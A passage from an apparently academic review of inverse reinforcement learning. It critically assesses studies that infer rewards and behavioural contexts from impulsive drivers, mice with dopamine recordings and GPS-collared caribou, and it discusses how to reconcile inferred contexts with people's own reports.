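They then combined the rewards to predict the questionnaire scores. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.72, compared with 0.48 for predictions from ordinary measures such as points and crashes. But the rewards in the first model were the ones that had already correlated with impulsivity in the same 47 people, including those later used for testing. This is leakage, so the 0.72 is probably too high. Testing on a new group of drivers would give a fairer figure.

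*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from the same 47 drivers with a model in which people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Drivers who reported more motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, tended to show a larger change in planning depth near the car ahead (correlation 0.29, or 0.42 after allowing for differences in game score). However, refits from different random starts agreed only weakly on which drivers had the larger changes (0.17 to 0.28).

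In a second game, 52 people crossed a road. The corresponding correlation with impulsivity was −0.18, or −0.25 after allowing for score, and neither was clearly different from zero. Kim and colleagues interpret the opposite signs in the two games as consistent, because planning became deeper near a vehicle in one game and shallower in the other. That is possible, but it would have been more convincing if they had predicted the change of sign before the second analysis.

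One analysis of the driving game attributes impulsive driving to what drivers find rewarding, and the other attributes it to how far ahead they look. Self-reported impulsivity correlates with both, so the questionnaire can't show which explanation is right. It would be better to ask drivers about a particular moment, using questions like "Did you see that the lane was about to close?" for evidence about foresight and "Did you enjoy getting past?" for evidence about reward.

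### Dopamine, video and other evidence from animals

Brain recordings are one substitute for reports. The Seoul group has also scanned people playing the driving game. Lee, Oh and Ahn (2024) present this as a preliminary study in *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit*.

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) compared the rewards they inferred for mice with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that is closely involved in learning from reward. They used 159 sequences of movements by mice in an open arena, much like the records that Ke and colleagues used to test SWIRL. The sequences contained ten kinds of movement, with the current movement as the state and the next as the action. Their method infers a distribution of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number. The average inferred reward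 had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine levels in the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions.

The method inferred the rewards without using the dopamine recordings, so even a weak correlation between the two is interesting, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Wu and colleagues chose a skewed family of distributions because earlier studies had found skewed dopamine signals, which makes a match in shape less surprising. They do not claim to recover a unique true reward.

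Potential shaping is a further difficulty, because the 0.3 depends partly on which of many equivalent rewards the method returned. A comparison with the prediction error would avoid this:

$$\delta = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The error $\delta$ is how much better or worse a step turned out than the animal expected, and $V$ is the value of a state under the fitted policy. Shaping cancels out of $\delta$, as it does in the STARC standard form. An influential theory holds that dopamine signals this error and not the reward itself. If so, a fully expected drink would produce little dopamine, however much the mouse wanted it.

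None of this tests whether rewards depend on context, because the model has only one reward distribution for each action. A modeller could test this by checking whether dopamine levels after the same movement differ depending on which context is active.

Video can check contexts more directly, at least when they correspond to visible behaviour. Larue, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring behavioural states from tracking data with hidden Markov models*, fitted 81 female caribou from two herds with collars carrying GPS and cameras. The cameras recorded a clip of nine or ten seconds every 20 minutes in daylight. The researchers inferred hidden states from how far and in what direction the animals moved, then compared those states with the behaviour in the clips. Their models have no rewards, so the comparison tests only the division into contexts.

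With two states, "stationary" and "travelling", the best match was 73.6%, for one herd with positions recorded every 20 minutes. With "foraging" as a third state and positions recorded every two hours, the match fell to 41.8% in one herd and 40.5% in the other. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. For instance, if one of two states made up 70% of both records, chance would give a 58% match, and a match of 73.6% would mean a kappa of only 0.37.

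The states also depended on the sampling interval. For the same caribou, the average "stationary" bout in the two-state model lasted 168 minutes with positions recorded every 20 minutes and 760 minutes with positions recorded every two hours. On average, models fitted at different intervals assigned different states about 21% of the time with two states and 46% with three. When a context's length changes this much with the recording schedule, it is weak evidence of how long the animal's motive lasts.

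Larue and colleagues call their study only a partial validation. A hidden state describes the whole interval between two positions, while a clip shows a few seconds at its start. A caribou that is resting in the clip may graze for the next two hours. They also used a deliberately simple model. Some states matched the clips much better than others. With three states and positions every 20 minutes, only 0.5% of "stationary" steps began with a clip of a travelling animal. Eating was the hardest behaviour to match, because caribou eat both while standing still and while moving.

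Continuous observation would reduce the problem with short clips. *Validating hidden Markov models for seabird behavioural inference* (Akeresola, Butler and colleagues, 2024) used records from observers who followed seabirds by boat and noted what the birds were doing. It used the boat's path as a proxy for the bird's.

An experimenter could test whether a mouse is thirsty by offering it water at random moments, wherever it is, and measuring how much it drinks. A video of the mouse walking towards the water port wouldn't show this. If the mouse drinks much more when the model's context is "thirsty" than when it is "tired", that supports the name "thirsty" with evidence that doesn't depend on the mouse's route. Drinking would reduce the mouse's thirst, so each mouse should get only a few offers, and the modeller should exclude the behaviour after each offer from the fit.

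### When the report and the model disagree

When the context a driver reports differs from the inferred one, the driver's later behaviour can help show which is wrong. The modeller fits one version of the model with the reported contexts and another with the inferred contexts, then compares how well they predict the next few actions. The driver must give the report before taking those actions. A driver who labels a moment while watching the replay already remembers what happened next, so using that label to predict it would be leakage.

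If the reported contexts predict behaviour better than the model's contexts do, the model is probably wrong. For example, a driver may have slowed down because a child was asleep in the back, when the model included only "hurried" and "not hurried". A wrong planning assumption can also make the fitted weights disagree with the reports. If drivers report that fuel mattered but its fitted weight is near zero, the modeller should try a longer planning horizon before doubting them, since the benefit of saving fuel comes late.

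If the inferred contexts predict well and the driver's reports predict no better than an observer's, the driver's reports are more likely to be wrong than the inferred contexts. The driver may not know what changed their driving, or may not want to admit it. Making the reports anonymous could help if the driver is reluctant. If neither the inferred contexts nor the driver's reports predict well, the disagreement isn't evidence for either.

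Sometimes the driver agrees that the inferred reward explains their behaviour but doesn't endorse it as a guide to how a car should drive. They may accept that they were hurried and cared more about time than about the distance to the car ahead, yet say they would never want a car to drive their children that way. The reward is then like the addicted smoker's reward for smoking in the previous section. It is still the right reward for predicting how the driver will drive the next morning they are late, but a poor one to build into a self-driving car.

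Studies should therefore ask separately what mattered on the drive and what the driver thinks should have mattered. A general question such as "What matters to you when you drive?" can lead even a driver who has just been tailgating to answer "safety". Comparing that answer with the fitted weights would suggest that the model or the driver was mistaken, when the driver had answered a different question.
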